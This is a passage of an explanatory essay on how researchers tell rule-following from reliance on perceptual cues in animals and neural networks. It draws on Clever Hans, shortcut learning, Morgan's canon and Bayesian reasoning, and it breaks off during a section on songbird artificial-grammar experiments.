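# Rule or perceptual cue: inferring the mechanism behind rule-like behaviour in animals and neural networks

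## The problem: one behaviour, two possible mechanisms

An animal or an artificial neural network can give every answer that a rule prescribes without using the rule, by responding to a simpler cue that leads to the same answers. Psychologists have been trying to distinguish using a rule from responding to a cue for more than a century, and their standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic.

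Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who spent four years instructing him with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. The horse answered by tapping his right forefoot. When a visitor asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and know the calendar. Fraud was hard to believe because von Osten charged no admission and some strangers got correct answers while he was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. One of them, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, began a closer investigation that October. His colleague Oskar Pfungst did the experiments and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1911).

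### Pfungst's tests

Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the correct answer with trials in which he did not and, as far as possible, nobody else present did either. A horse that calculates should do equally well in both.

The horse Hans rarely answered correctly when nobody present knew the answer. When an experimenter held up numeral cards that only Hans could see, he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner had seen the card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans knew both. He got 3 of 31 sums right. The experimenters then told each other their numbers and repeated every sum, and he got 29 of 31 right. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, tiredness or a bad mood would have lowered his scores in both.

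It was hard to keep the answer from everyone present. In one series, Hans named the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper was standing there and knew those four answers.

So Hans depended on somebody who knew the answer, but these trials didn't show how it reached him. Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. The signal was therefore visual, and Pfungst found it by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part, tapping while 25 people concentrated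 on numbers. All but two made the same movements, which seldom reached a millimetre.

Von Osten and his supporters explained the failures by saying that a sensitive horse notices when the questioner doesn't know the answer, loses respect for him and plays about. The blind trials alone can't rule this out, but Pfungst did so with a further series in which he gave the signals deliberately. He asked for 3 plus 4, knowing that the answer was 7, but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result.

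Even the horse's mistakes and tapping speed could be explained either by counting or by responding to the questioner's movements. Hans was often out by one because the questioner raised his head a moment too early or too late, but a pupil who miscounted would make the same error. He also tapped faster when the number was large, because questioners leaned further forward for large numbers and he tapped faster the further they leaned. A horse that was counting might also have sped up to finish sooner.

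### Why more of the same trials would not have helped

In an ordinary demonstration, the horse could see the questioner, who knew the answer. It would have tapped the same number of times whether it was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner's head, so more demonstrations of this kind could not have shown which it was doing.

Suppose that a calculating horse and a head-watching horse would each be right nine times in ten when the questioner knows the answer. Correct responses are then equally likely on either explanation, so no number of them changes the odds between the two. If the questioner does not know the answer, the calculating horse should still be right nine times in ten, but the head-watching horse perhaps only one time in ten. A single wrong answer would then favour head-watching by nine to one.

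A *rule* is a relation among items that applies whatever the items look or sound like. For example, "the first and last are the same" is a rule because it can be true of three notes or three coloured shapes. A *perceptual cue* is a directly sensed feature that can guide a response without the rule, such as the jerk of a questioner's head.

A *confound* is a feature of the stimuli that varies with the rule, so that both predict the same responses. Confounds are common in experiments on counting. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* that a picture with more shapes normally also has a greater total length of edge. An animal that picks the picture with more shapes may be using either the number of shapes or the length of edge.

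A *diagnostic test* is one on which the competing explanations predict different responses. For example, if two pictures have the same number of shapes but different total edge lengths, an animal has reason to prefer one of them if it chooses by edge length, but not if it chooses by number.

*Associative learning* is learning, from pairing and reward, which stimuli, responses and outcomes go together. Hans learned to stop at the head jerk because stopping there brought him a carrot. Pfungst could only reconstruct how this came about, but his account is plausible. In it, von Osten, who was trying to teach arithmetic, would set up three pins, say the number and bend down to watch the hoof. At the third tap he straightened up without noticing that he did. Sometimes the movement made the horse stop, and von Osten gave him a carrot only then. Von Osten later replaced the pins with balls, and the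 words he spoke kept changing, so only the movement stayed constant.

### How a neural network comes to the same point

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A network that sorts pictures takes in the brightness values of a picture and outputs a score for each category. At the start, the weights are more or less random, and so are the scores.

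The programmer trains the network on a large set of examples, each with its correct answer. For each batch of examples, the training procedure measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of these steps, the outputs mostly match the correct answers, though nobody has written the intended rule into the program. Standard training measures only the output, so it rewards a right answer however the network reached it, much as von Osten did with his carrots.

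Programmers usually set some examples aside at random before training and test the finished network on them. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a confound, because the examples set aside contain the confound too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, every moon was at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could sort the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position, and no score on held-back pictures from the same source could show which it used. When the stars and moons were put in new places, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned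 position.

Machine-learning researchers call such a solution a shortcut, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that some of them call it Clever Hans behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one example, an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because of a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures.

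Researchers in both fields know the story of Clever Hans, but the problem persists. In most animal experiments that involve people, the experimenter knows the right answer, although researchers have long had apparatus that separates the experimenter from the animal. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that journals were still publishing studies without proper controls for cuing. He wrote the article after reviewing another manuscript in which the experimenter set out the choices, watched the animal choose and recorded the result. Melanie Mitchell made a similar complaint about AI research in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. AI systems beat people on many tests of humanlike abilities but struggle with real tasks that call for the same abilities. Mitchell suspects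 this is partly because researchers neglect the experimental methods that psychologists developed for studying babies and animals.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The statement that Hans the horse can add might mean that his taps match the sums, that they would still match in new cases, or that something inside him represents addition. The evidence for each claim is different, but people move from one claim to the next without noticing.

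We can tell whether behaviour matches the rule by counting correct responses. Hans's admirers were right that his behaviour did. He scored between 90 and 100% in most series of tapping tests when he could see a questioner who knew the answer.

Whether the match would hold in new cases depends on what is new about them. Hans solved sums he had never practised, and von Osten concluded that the horse must have grasped what numbers are. A patient teacher could drill all 25 ways to add two numbers and get no more than 10, but with larger numbers and longer sums there are soon too many combinations to drill. His argument therefore counts against memorised answers, but not against head-watching, because Hans could watch the questioner's head during any sum. Hans did about as well on new sums, but often failed with new questioners. He gave most people no response at all, and at first his answers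 were dependable only with von Osten and a zoologist named Schillings, though Pfungst soon did as well after befriending him. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans nearly always failed, even with von Osten.

Hans was, if anything, too good at new problems. Pfungst remarks that von Osten kept strictly to his syllabus and so never asked Hans for the logarithm of 1000. If he had, he would have been amazed to find that Hans had no difficulty with it.

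The remaining question is whether the system represents the rule, meaning that some internal state stands for the relation and the system's responses depend on that state. Success on new cases is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. A printed table of all sums up to 1000 agrees with addition wherever anyone is likely to check, yet it doesn't perform addition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises AI research for overlooking this and treating a match between inputs and outputs as enough to show that a machine and a person think alike.

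A failed test needs as much scrutiny as a passed one, because an incidental feature of the task can cause the failure. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of dogs that have to keep track of a hidden reward. The experimenter hides the reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at this, and early studies concluded that they could not follow an object out of sight. Later work found that the container itself distracted them, and several independent measures now suggest that they can. Language models used to struggle with sums involving large numbers for a similar reason. These models receive text in chunks, and while a common number such as 100 may be a single chunk, long numbers are split awkwardly. When researchers reduced this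 problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

### Cheaper does not mean true

Head-watching won out as the explanation of Hans because it predicted the results of trials on which the other explanations went wrong. It also credits him with less, since he needs no knowledge of numbers, German or the calendar. Many psychologists prefer such explanations on principle, following C. Lloyd Morgan's maxim of 1894, but that preference could not have settled the case. Berlin in 1904 had plenty of explanations that credited Hans with little, and most of them were false. One observer was certain that the cue was the hand going into the pocket with the carrots, but when Pfungst tried it, the horse took no notice. Others held that Hans had memorised his answers, but then he would have read the numeral cards correctly whether or not the questioner had seen them.

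Reading these movements was difficult. Hans picked up movements that professional trainers had missed, from as far as three and a half metres away, and responded in about three tenths of a second. Pfungst concluded that the horse saw movement far better than the average person and could concentrate on it intensely. Stumpf admits in the book's introduction that he had not expected the signals to be movements, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed. The correct explanation had seemed to him the more extravagant one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* goes further and calls reading posture far more impressive than arithmetic would have been.

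Which explanation is simpler thus depends on which abilities one counts. Head-watching requires fewer concepts than arithmetic but much better eyesight. MaBouDi and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their bees, because it is not obvious whether a sense of number or a sensitivity to edges and patterns would be simpler for an insect to have. Rather than rely on intuition, they built a working model of the cue-based explanation to see how simple the mechanism could be.

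## Morgan's canon and the case for preferring the cheaper explanation

C. Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) was a British founder of comparative psychology, the study of behaviour and its mechanisms across species. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), he told readers never to attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if one lower on the "psychological scale" could explain it. Others soon renamed this principle Morgan's canon. Psychologists still cite it when choosing between a rule and a perceptual cue as the explanation for a behaviour, usually in favour of the cue.

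### What Morgan was arguing against

In the 1880s there were few experiments on animal intelligence, so psychologists relied on stories. George Romanes, a friend of Charles Darwin, collected many of them in *Animal Intelligence* (1882). Most of the observers were amateurs. Romanes wanted their reports of what animals did, but he felt obliged to quote them in full, so he also printed their opinions about why. One observer who had watched ants bury their dead described a funeral procession. Another thought the ants had killed some idle workers and then buried them. Romanes regarded the burials as an instinct that kept the colony clean. Later psychologists ridiculed him for the funeral story anyway, and Thomas (2019) concludes in *Morgan's Canon* that two of the most prominent, Margaret Washburn and Wilhelm Wundt, had not read his explanation.

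Textbooks often present the canon as an attack on Romanes. Thomas rejects this, because Morgan called Romanes's collection of observations most valuable and praised his work in a eulogy in 1895. But *Consciousness reduced*, a history of early evolutionary psychology, mentions an acerbic exchange between the two men about instinct in *Nature* in 1884. Both accounts can be right, since Morgan could welcome the observations and still object to how people interpreted them.

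Morgan's own dog illustrates his concern. It had learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head, and a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have supposed that it understood how the latch worked. Morgan knew that the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and had learned from the escape that followed. Both explanations fit the finished trick, so telling them apart requires knowing how the dog learned it.

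Immediately after stating his principle, Morgan answered the objection that it would make psychologists overlook the simplest explanation. Simplicity, he replied, was "no necessary criterion" of truth. He thought it was generally simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as one would explain a person's, and he wanted to break that habit. Explaining the ants' behaviour as a funeral procession is simple in this way because it relies on a familiar human custom.

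Morgan reworded the canon in 1903 because people had misunderstood it. Under the new wording, a lower process took precedence only if it could "fairly" explain the behaviour. He also added that a psychologist may explain the behaviour by a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has that process. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes this exception in full.

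### What people take the canon to mean

Despite Morgan's reply, most psychologists have read the canon as a principle of parsimony, an instruction to choose the simplest explanation. The earliest example Thomas found dates from 1896. Of 32 textbooks on the history of psychology published between 1991 and 2005, 18 made the same mistake, and only three gave a generally accurate account. The canon is usually compared with Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Heyes (2011) points out in *Simple Minds* that Ockham's razor concerns how many causes an explanation uses, while the canon concerns what kind they are.

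Other readers treat the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to animals. As *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) describes this reading, researchers must show that basic mechanisms cannot account for a behaviour before they attribute it to something more human-like. This reading fits the story of the ants well but fits Morgan's method less well. His method involved some anthropomorphism, because he thought that psychologists had to begin by examining their own minds and then reason by analogy to the animal's.

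A third reading treats the canon as a conclusion from evolutionary theory. Only this reading gives a reason to think the lower explanation is true, and it is discussed more fully below.

Users of the canon also disagree about what to do when a higher and a lower explanation fit the data equally well. Fitzpatrick distinguishes several positions in *Against Morgan's Canon*. Some early twentieth-century behaviourists banned mental explanations of animal behaviour. Many current authors accept the lower explanation until new evidence turns up, and others merely withhold belief from the higher one. A few may mean the canon only as a warning to students about cases like Clever Hans. Morgan himself wavered between accepting the lower explanation and suspending judgement. The difference matters because a researcher who concludes that an animal cannot count needs evidence for that claim, whereas one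 who suspends judgement has made no claim.

Philosophers mostly argue about the canon from published papers, but Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina surveyed 220 comparative psychologists about it, in a study published in 2025. Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* reports that about half said the canon, or the distinction between associative and cognitive explanations, was useful for designing control experiments. Halina reports that parsimony is the dominant reading of the canon, and that scientists do not seem to regard it as drawing a line between associative and cognitive processes, which is surprising because published arguments so often use it to favour associative explanations. *Morgan’s ghosts* (2025), a commentary on the survey, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it less dogmatically than their predecessors did.

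An earlier survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (2021), reported that over 70% of 210 researchers agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the canon is important for interpreting results. The lower figure in the later survey does not show a decline in support, because that question was about designing controls. In written comments, many of the earlier respondents warned against applying the canon blindly, and most of those who defended it were actually defending something else, such as parsimony or an argument from evolutionary descent. Agreement with "Morgan's canon" is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher would do with a particular result.

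### Nine kinds of simplicity

An explanation is *cheaper* than its rival if it credits the animal with simpler cognition, but Voudouris collects nine different definitions of cognitive simplicity from the literature.

| Kind of simplicity | The simpler process is the one that |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | most resembles the process behind human behaviour |
| Ubiquity | more species have |
| Recency | evolved earlier |
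| Biological process | uses less energy |
| Computational | is more efficient as a computation |
| Cladistic | an ancestral species already had |
| Ontological | has fewer distinct sub-processes |
| Representational | uses simpler mental representations, such as thoughts about things rather than thoughts about thoughts |
| Minimal experience | needs less learning to produce the behaviour |

These definitions of simplicity conflict. Associative learning is simple in the sense that it is very common among animals. But it often takes long experience, whereas an animal with a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, might respond correctly at once. Some authors have therefore called theory of mind the simpler explanation, although few species are likely to have it.

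A dispute over scratching puffins illustrates this. In 2020 Fayet, Hansen and Biro described two Atlantic puffins that appeared to scratch themselves with sticks. One was seen on the water in Wales but not recorded, and the other was recorded four years later at a nesting site in Iceland. They argued that the birds were using the sticks as tools for body care, a behaviour that researchers had until then documented only in primates and elephants.

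Other biologists soon offered alternatives. Farrar suggested that a puffin playing with a stick had scratched an itch with it by accident, and noted that both birds scratched places they could easily reach without one. Auersperg and colleagues suggested that the sticks were nest material, or a signal that the bird intended to nest. Fayet and colleagues had already rejected nest-building because puffins usually line their nests with soft material and the Welsh bird was far from any nest. Auersperg and colleagues answered with photographs of puffins carrying sticks in the nesting season.

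Accidental scratching is simpler than tool use if simplicity means ubiquity, because birds often scratch themselves with their beaks and tool use is rare in the animal kingdom. Cladistic simplicity can instead favour tool use, because nest-building already requires fine control of the beak and some understanding of what different materials are good for, so a puffin that uses a stick as a tool needs little that puffins did not have before. But cladistic simplicity can also favour the play explanation, which Farrar defended by pointing out that herons and cormorants, which are also waterbirds, play with objects.

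None of these arguments adds anything to the two observations. It would help more to know whether puffins pick up sticks more often when they itch, or whether they use them on places their beaks cannot reach. The answer might not have shocked Morgan. *Morgan's ghosts* notes that in a later book he marvelled at a digger wasp that uses a pebble to hammer down the earth over its burrow.

### Does evolution favour the lower explanation?

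Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree with most philosophers, who have thought that Morgan's own argument for the canon was fatally flawed. They find that the argument assumes that an organism with a higher mental faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage.

Suppose a lower faculty is enough to produce some behaviour. The first assumption implies that the animal has that faculty whether or not it also has the higher one. The second implies that the higher faculty cannot have evolved to produce this behaviour, because the lower one already did. The behaviour is therefore no reason to attribute the higher faculty to the animal as well. Clatterbuck and Sober are mainly interested in how the argument fits into Morgan's wider theory and do not set out to defend the canon.

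The second assumption is necessary. If every animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one, the lower faculty must be at least as common, but that alone does not make the lower explanation more probable. Voudouris reports the philosopher Tobias Starzak's argument that the competing explanations are "lower faculty without the higher" and "both faculties", and that nothing in logic makes the first more probable than the second. If a hundred species all learn by association and seventy of them can also plan, associative learning is more common than planning, but a species chosen at random is more likely to have both than to have associative learning alone.

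Neither assumption is safe. Godfrey-Smith, in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2017), calls a sequence of faculties tower-like if one must evolve before the next and animals keep both. Every animal with the later faculty also has the earlier one only if the sequence is tower-like, and he leaves open which faculties follow this pattern. The second assumption can fail because a faculty that evolved for one purpose can serve another. If puffins do scratch with sticks, for example, they might be using skills that evolved for nest-building. Morgan's 1903 exception covers this case if there is independent evidence of the faculty.

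The philosopher Elliott Sober had earlier shown that evolutionary reasoning can also count against the canon. His argument uses cladistic parsimony, the principle of choosing the family tree with the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees behave alike in some task and that humans do it by a higher faculty. If chimpanzees use the same faculty, it could have evolved once, in a common ancestor, whereas if they use a different mechanism, the two may have had to evolve separately. A shared faculty requires fewer changes, so parsimony favours the higher explanation for the chimpanzee.

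The strength of this argument depends on what the common ancestor could do. If it already had the lower mechanism, and humans added the higher one after the two lineages split, this explanation also requires only one new faculty, so counting new faculties favours neither explanation. The argument is weaker still for distant relatives such as crows. Complex organs sometimes evolve more than once, as the placenta did in mammals, reptiles and some fish, and lineages also lose abilities, as the flightless cormorant lost flight.

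A more common defence of the canon appeals to frequency. Sara Shettleworth argues that psychologists should prefer processes that they already know to be widespread, such as classical conditioning. Heyes notes that researchers have found associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, in bees, snails and flatworms, and apparently in a single-celled organism. It also matters in nature. Male blue gourami fish that had learned that a light predicted the arrival of a female courted more when the light came on and fathered about ten times as many young as untrained males.

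Critics suspect that this reasoning is circular, because psychologists who accept the associative explanation whenever it is available will find associative learning everywhere. The experiments that Heyes cites provide better evidence than that. The good ones compare animals for which a light predicts food with animals that receive as many lights and as much food, but with no relation between the two. The best also test for finer effects such as blocking, in which an animal that has already learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that accompanies the light. But the psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued that richer information processing explains even standard conditioning results better than simple associations do. So we know that a pattern of learning is widespread, but the mechanism behind it is still in dispute.

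### Correcting one bias or two

The practical defence of the canon is that people are too ready to see human minds in animals and need something to restrain them. Karin-D'Arcy argued in 2005 that the canon pushes psychologists to investigate further and so to do better science. Fitzpatrick asks why they should look harder only for simpler explanations. For decades in the twentieth century, psychologists assumed without direct evidence that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, because they were anxious to avoid anthropomorphism.

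Fitzpatrick also thinks that the canon can stop good research. Karl von Frisch took decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell one another the location and quality of food. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees simply followed the scent of returning foragers. If von Frisch had accepted it at the start, as the stronger versions of the canon recommend, he might have had no reason to continue. A researcher who only suspended judgement could have carried on, so the example counts more against accepting the lower explanation by default than against withholding belief from the higher one.

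Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with the principle that nobody should endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. This evidence includes what we know about the species' brain, ecology and relatives. Fruit flies probably cannot monitor their own thoughts, because their brains are tiny, but that gives no reason to expect the same of apes.

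Heyes, an expert on associative learning who thinks too many of her colleagues ignore it, reaches a similar position from the other side. Her example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues with six female chimpanzees. On each trial, a chimpanzee took one of two kinds of coloured token from a bucket. Either kind earned her a piece of banana, but one kind also earned a piece for a partner next door. The chimpanzees chose the generous token significantly more often when they had a partner, but chose at random when they didn't. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

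The banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Heyes suggests that the chimpanzees came to like the rustling because banana always followed it. A generous choice produced two lots of rustling, their own and the partner's, while a selfish choice produced one. Without a partner there was no second rustle, and so no preference for the generous option. On this account, a chimpanzee could make the generous choice without knowing or caring that it benefits her partner.

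Heyes does not claim that the rustling account is correct. She wants psychologists to consider associative learning as a possible explanation for every new case of clever behaviour, to state it and its rival precisely enough that they predict different things, and then to test them. An easy test here would be to give the partner an unwrapped banana. The rustling account predicts that the preference would disappear, while a chimpanzee who cared about her partner should still choose the generous token as long as she could see her partner eat.

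In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes the standard method, under which a cognitive explanation of animal behaviour is legitimate only after researchers have ruled out the associative ones. Few people would meet that standard if they had to show that association played no part in what they did. In 2013 Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals by an inflated idea of how people perform.

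The evidence Heyes collects supports him. In one experiment, rats had to find a hidden platform in a swimming pool. Those that had already learned to find it by a visible marker learned very little about where it lay in relation to the objects around the pool, an effect called blocking. In another, people played a computer game in which they had to find food for three blind mice, and they showed the same effect when they already knew a shape that marked the goal. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason about space, so by the same standard, blocking in rats doesn't prove that rats cannot. It doesn't show that they can, either, so the charge of unequal treatment leaves the question about rats open.

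The main objection to relying on evidence alone is that the evidence may not decide between explanations. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, a reply to Starzak, agrees that the canon leads to unjustified verdicts, but warns that the alternative produces "deadlocked juries", because the results of animal experiments usually fit several explanations. Beckers and colleagues, introducing a set of articles on whether animals reason or merely associate, also saw a stalemate, though they did not expect general principles such as the canon to end it. If the evidence supports the competing explanations equally, deadlock is the right result, and choosing the less cognitively demanding explanation would only conceal the tie.

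Simplicity can still help researchers think of explanations worth testing, which is the only use Voudouris defends. It is not a reason to believe any of those explanations. Good alternatives are hard to invent. Psychologists had studied memory in food-storing birds for at least two decades before anyone published a detailed associative model of it. Asking "what is the least this animal would need?" narrows the search, because most measures of simplicity have a minimum and no maximum. The measures conflict, but that does no harm here, since researchers who start from different measures will come up with different alternatives.

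### Is the cheaper explanation a null hypothesis?

Many psychologists also privilege the associative explanation by calling it the null hypothesis. In statistics, a null hypothesis is a precise claim such as "the animal chooses at random". It fixes the probability of every possible score, so an experimenter can calculate how often random choice would produce a score at least as high as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the experimenter usually rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise, the experimenter has failed to reject it, which does not show that it is true.

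William Bausman and Marta Halina argued in 2018 that the associative explanation is usually a "pseudo-null" hypothesis. Psychologists accept it by default until someone refutes it, because it is simpler. But it is a substantive claim about a mechanism and seldom comes with a calculated probability for each score. Statistical reasoning therefore doesn't justify this default, which rests only on a preference for simplicity.

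Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss had objected in 2014 that such a default favours one kind of mistake. A psychologist can wrongly attribute a human-like trait to an animal, which is anthropomorphism, or wrongly deny it one, which they called anthropectomy. The risks of these two mistakes can be very unequal. Suppose one animal follows a rule on 80% of trials, another picks at random between two options, and each gets ten trials. To keep the risk of crediting the random animal with the rule below 5%, the experimenter has to require at least nine correct choices. The random animal reaches nine about 1% of the time. But the animal that follows the rule falls short about 62% of the time, and an experimenter who then concludes that it does not use the rule will be wrong.

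More trials would reduce both risks, so part of this problem comes from small experiments. The problem gets worse when the default explanation can fit almost any result. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use the term "unlimited associative learning" for a powerful form of association that lets an animal learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions and build on what it has learned. Halina argued in 2022 that this kind of learning could explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning in animals. If researchers must reject it before considering causal reasoning, they may never consider causal reasoning at all. She recommends comparing a wider range of hypotheses and looking at the animals' errors, biases and limits as well as their successes.

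*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* classes the canon as a biased principle but argues that the field gains when some researchers follow it and others follow the opposite principle. That seems a reasonable way to divide up research projects, but it doesn't help a reader judge how far a set of results supports the rule.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives the odds between two explanations after an experiment. The prior odds are how much more plausible the first explanation is than the second before the experiment. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results if the first explanation is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

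Suppose an animal has learned to choose whichever of two pictures has more shapes. It might be using the number of shapes or the total length of their edges. From what we know of the species, we think the edge explanation is four times as plausible as the number explanation. We then run ten diagnostic trials in which the pictures differ in number but have equal total edge length. An animal that follows the number rule should choose the picture with more shapes on 80% of trials, allowing for lapses. An animal that uses only edge length would have to guess, so it should choose that picture on 50%. Our animal chooses the picture with more shapes on 8 of the 10 trials.

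Each choice of the larger number is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as probable under the rule as under the cue. Each choice of the smaller number is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. For the whole series,

likelihood ratio = 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9.

The prior odds for the rule were 1 to 4, so the new odds are 6.9 ÷ 4, or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the rule. That is a probability of about 63%, which makes the rule more likely than the cue but is too low to claim a discovery. With seven choices of the larger number instead of eight, the cue would still be more likely, by about 2.3 to 1.

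Eight out of ten is not significant at the 5% level, because random choice would produce eight or more about 5.5% of the time. A researcher who treated the cue as the null hypothesis would therefore have kept it, even though the result is nearly seven times as probable under the rule as under the cue.

Ordinary trials, in which the picture with more shapes also has more edge, are like the demonstrations in which Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer. Every choice in an ordinary trial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a thousand of them would leave the odds at 4 to 1 for the cue. Another ten diagnostic trials with the same success rate would raise the total likelihood ratio to about 47 and the odds for the rule to nearly 12 to 1.

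If Morgan's canon belongs anywhere in this calculation, it belongs in the prior odds. A prior of 4 to 1 for the cue is reasonable if it comes from knowledge of the species. But the canon would make the prior favour the cue for every species and task, which is hard to justify when fruit flies and chimpanzees differ so much. Enough diagnostic trials can outweigh even a strong prior. Someone who began at 20 to 1 for the cue would still favour it by about 3 to 1 if 8 out of 10 trials favoured the rule, but would favour the rule by more than 2 to 1 if 16 out of 20 did.

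A researcher may also decide to publish the claim that an animal uses the rule only when the odds in its favour reach, say, 20 to 1. This resembles the version of the canon in which one withholds belief in the higher explanation. But the researcher chooses the threshold according to how bad a mistake would be, and the same threshold can apply to the claim that the animal uses the cue.

### Why flexible hypotheses pay a penalty

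Each explanation in the example predicted a definite rate, but explanations in psychology are often vaguer. Suppose a critic replaces the edge explanation with the claim that the animal learned some unspecified association during training. Depending on the association, the animal might choose the larger number on anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of trials, and the critic considers all these rates equally likely in advance.

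After the experiment, the critic can correctly point out that an association leading to a rate of 80% fits the result exactly as well as the rule does, but the association hypothesis also allowed many other rates. The right quantity to compare is the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the result averaged over everything a hypothesis allowed, with each possibility weighted by how plausible it was beforehand.

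Ten trials can give eleven scores, from 0 to 10. If all rates are equally likely in advance under the flexible hypothesis, each score has a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Under the rule, a score of exactly 8 has a probability of about 30%. A score of 8 favours the rule by about 3.3 to 1, even though the best version of the flexible hypothesis fits just as well. A score of 2 would also have a probability of about 9% under the flexible hypothesis, but less than one in ten thousand under the rule. Because the probabilities of all possible scores must add up to 1, a hypothesis that spreads them evenly across every score cannot give a high probability to any of them.

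Statisticians sometimes call this penalty an automatic Ockham's razor, which makes it easy to confuse with Morgan's canon. The penalty depends on how widely a hypothesis spreads its predictions, not on how advanced a mental faculty it involves. In this example the two conflict, because "some association or other" involves a less advanced faculty than a number rule but spreads its predictions more widely, and so receives the larger penalty. With prior odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, it would still be slightly ahead after the experiment, by about 1.2 to 1, but only because of the prior.

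A similar concern lies behind a complaint by Smith and Church, who study both animal and human cognition, that psychologists have stretched the idea of associative learning to cover performances it does not suit, and have impoverished it in the process. They would rather give it a clear operational definition, so that some results count against it. Vagueness is just as much of a problem for the higher explanations. Heyes remarks that it is often hard to tell what a claim about an animal's "understanding" means. If such a claim is compatible with any score, it incurs the same penalty. Her own explanation of the generous chimpanzees is associative but not at all flexible, because it predicts that their preference should disappear if the partner's banana is no longer wrapped in noisy paper.

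## Transfer to new material: songbirds and artificial grammars

A *transfer test* is meant to distinguish learning a rule from memorising particular sounds. The experimenter trains an animal on one set of sounds, then tests whether it responds correctly to new sounds arranged by the same rule, where memory of the original sounds would not help. How much a success proves depends on how new the sounds are, and researchers have argued about this at length in studies of birds that learned artificial song patterns.

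### Two patterns and the memory they need

An *artificial grammar* is a small set of made-up rules that generates strings of sounds or symbols for experiments. The grammar (AB)ⁿ repeats the pair AB n times, giving AB, ABAB, ABABAB. The grammar AⁿBⁿ puts n A's before n B's, giving AB, AABB, AAABBB. Each letter stands for a category of sounds, so A might be any rattle and B any warble.

The second pattern can arise from *centre-embedding*, which means placing one matched pair inside another. In the sentence "The dog the cat scratched barked", for example, "the cat scratched" sits inside "the dog barked". In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion, the embedding of a unit inside a larger unit of the same kind, might be the only uniquely human part of the language faculty. AⁿBⁿ seemed to offer a way to test other species for recursion.

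Linguists rank grammars partly by the memory needed to recognise their strings. Suppose a device receives a string one sound at a time and has only ten internal states for storing what came before. Ten states are enough for (AB)ⁿ, because the device mainly has to track whether the last sound was an A or a B. For AⁿBⁿ it must also track the number of A's. If it processes eleven separate runs, from one A up to eleven A's, and starts afresh each time, at least two runs must leave it in the same state, say the runs of four and seven. It will then respond identically to whatever follows them, so if it accepts four A's followed by four B's, it will also wrongly accept seven A's followed by four B's. A device with a thousand states makes the same mistake with longer strings. Recognising every string of AⁿBⁿ therefore requires a memory with no fixed limit.

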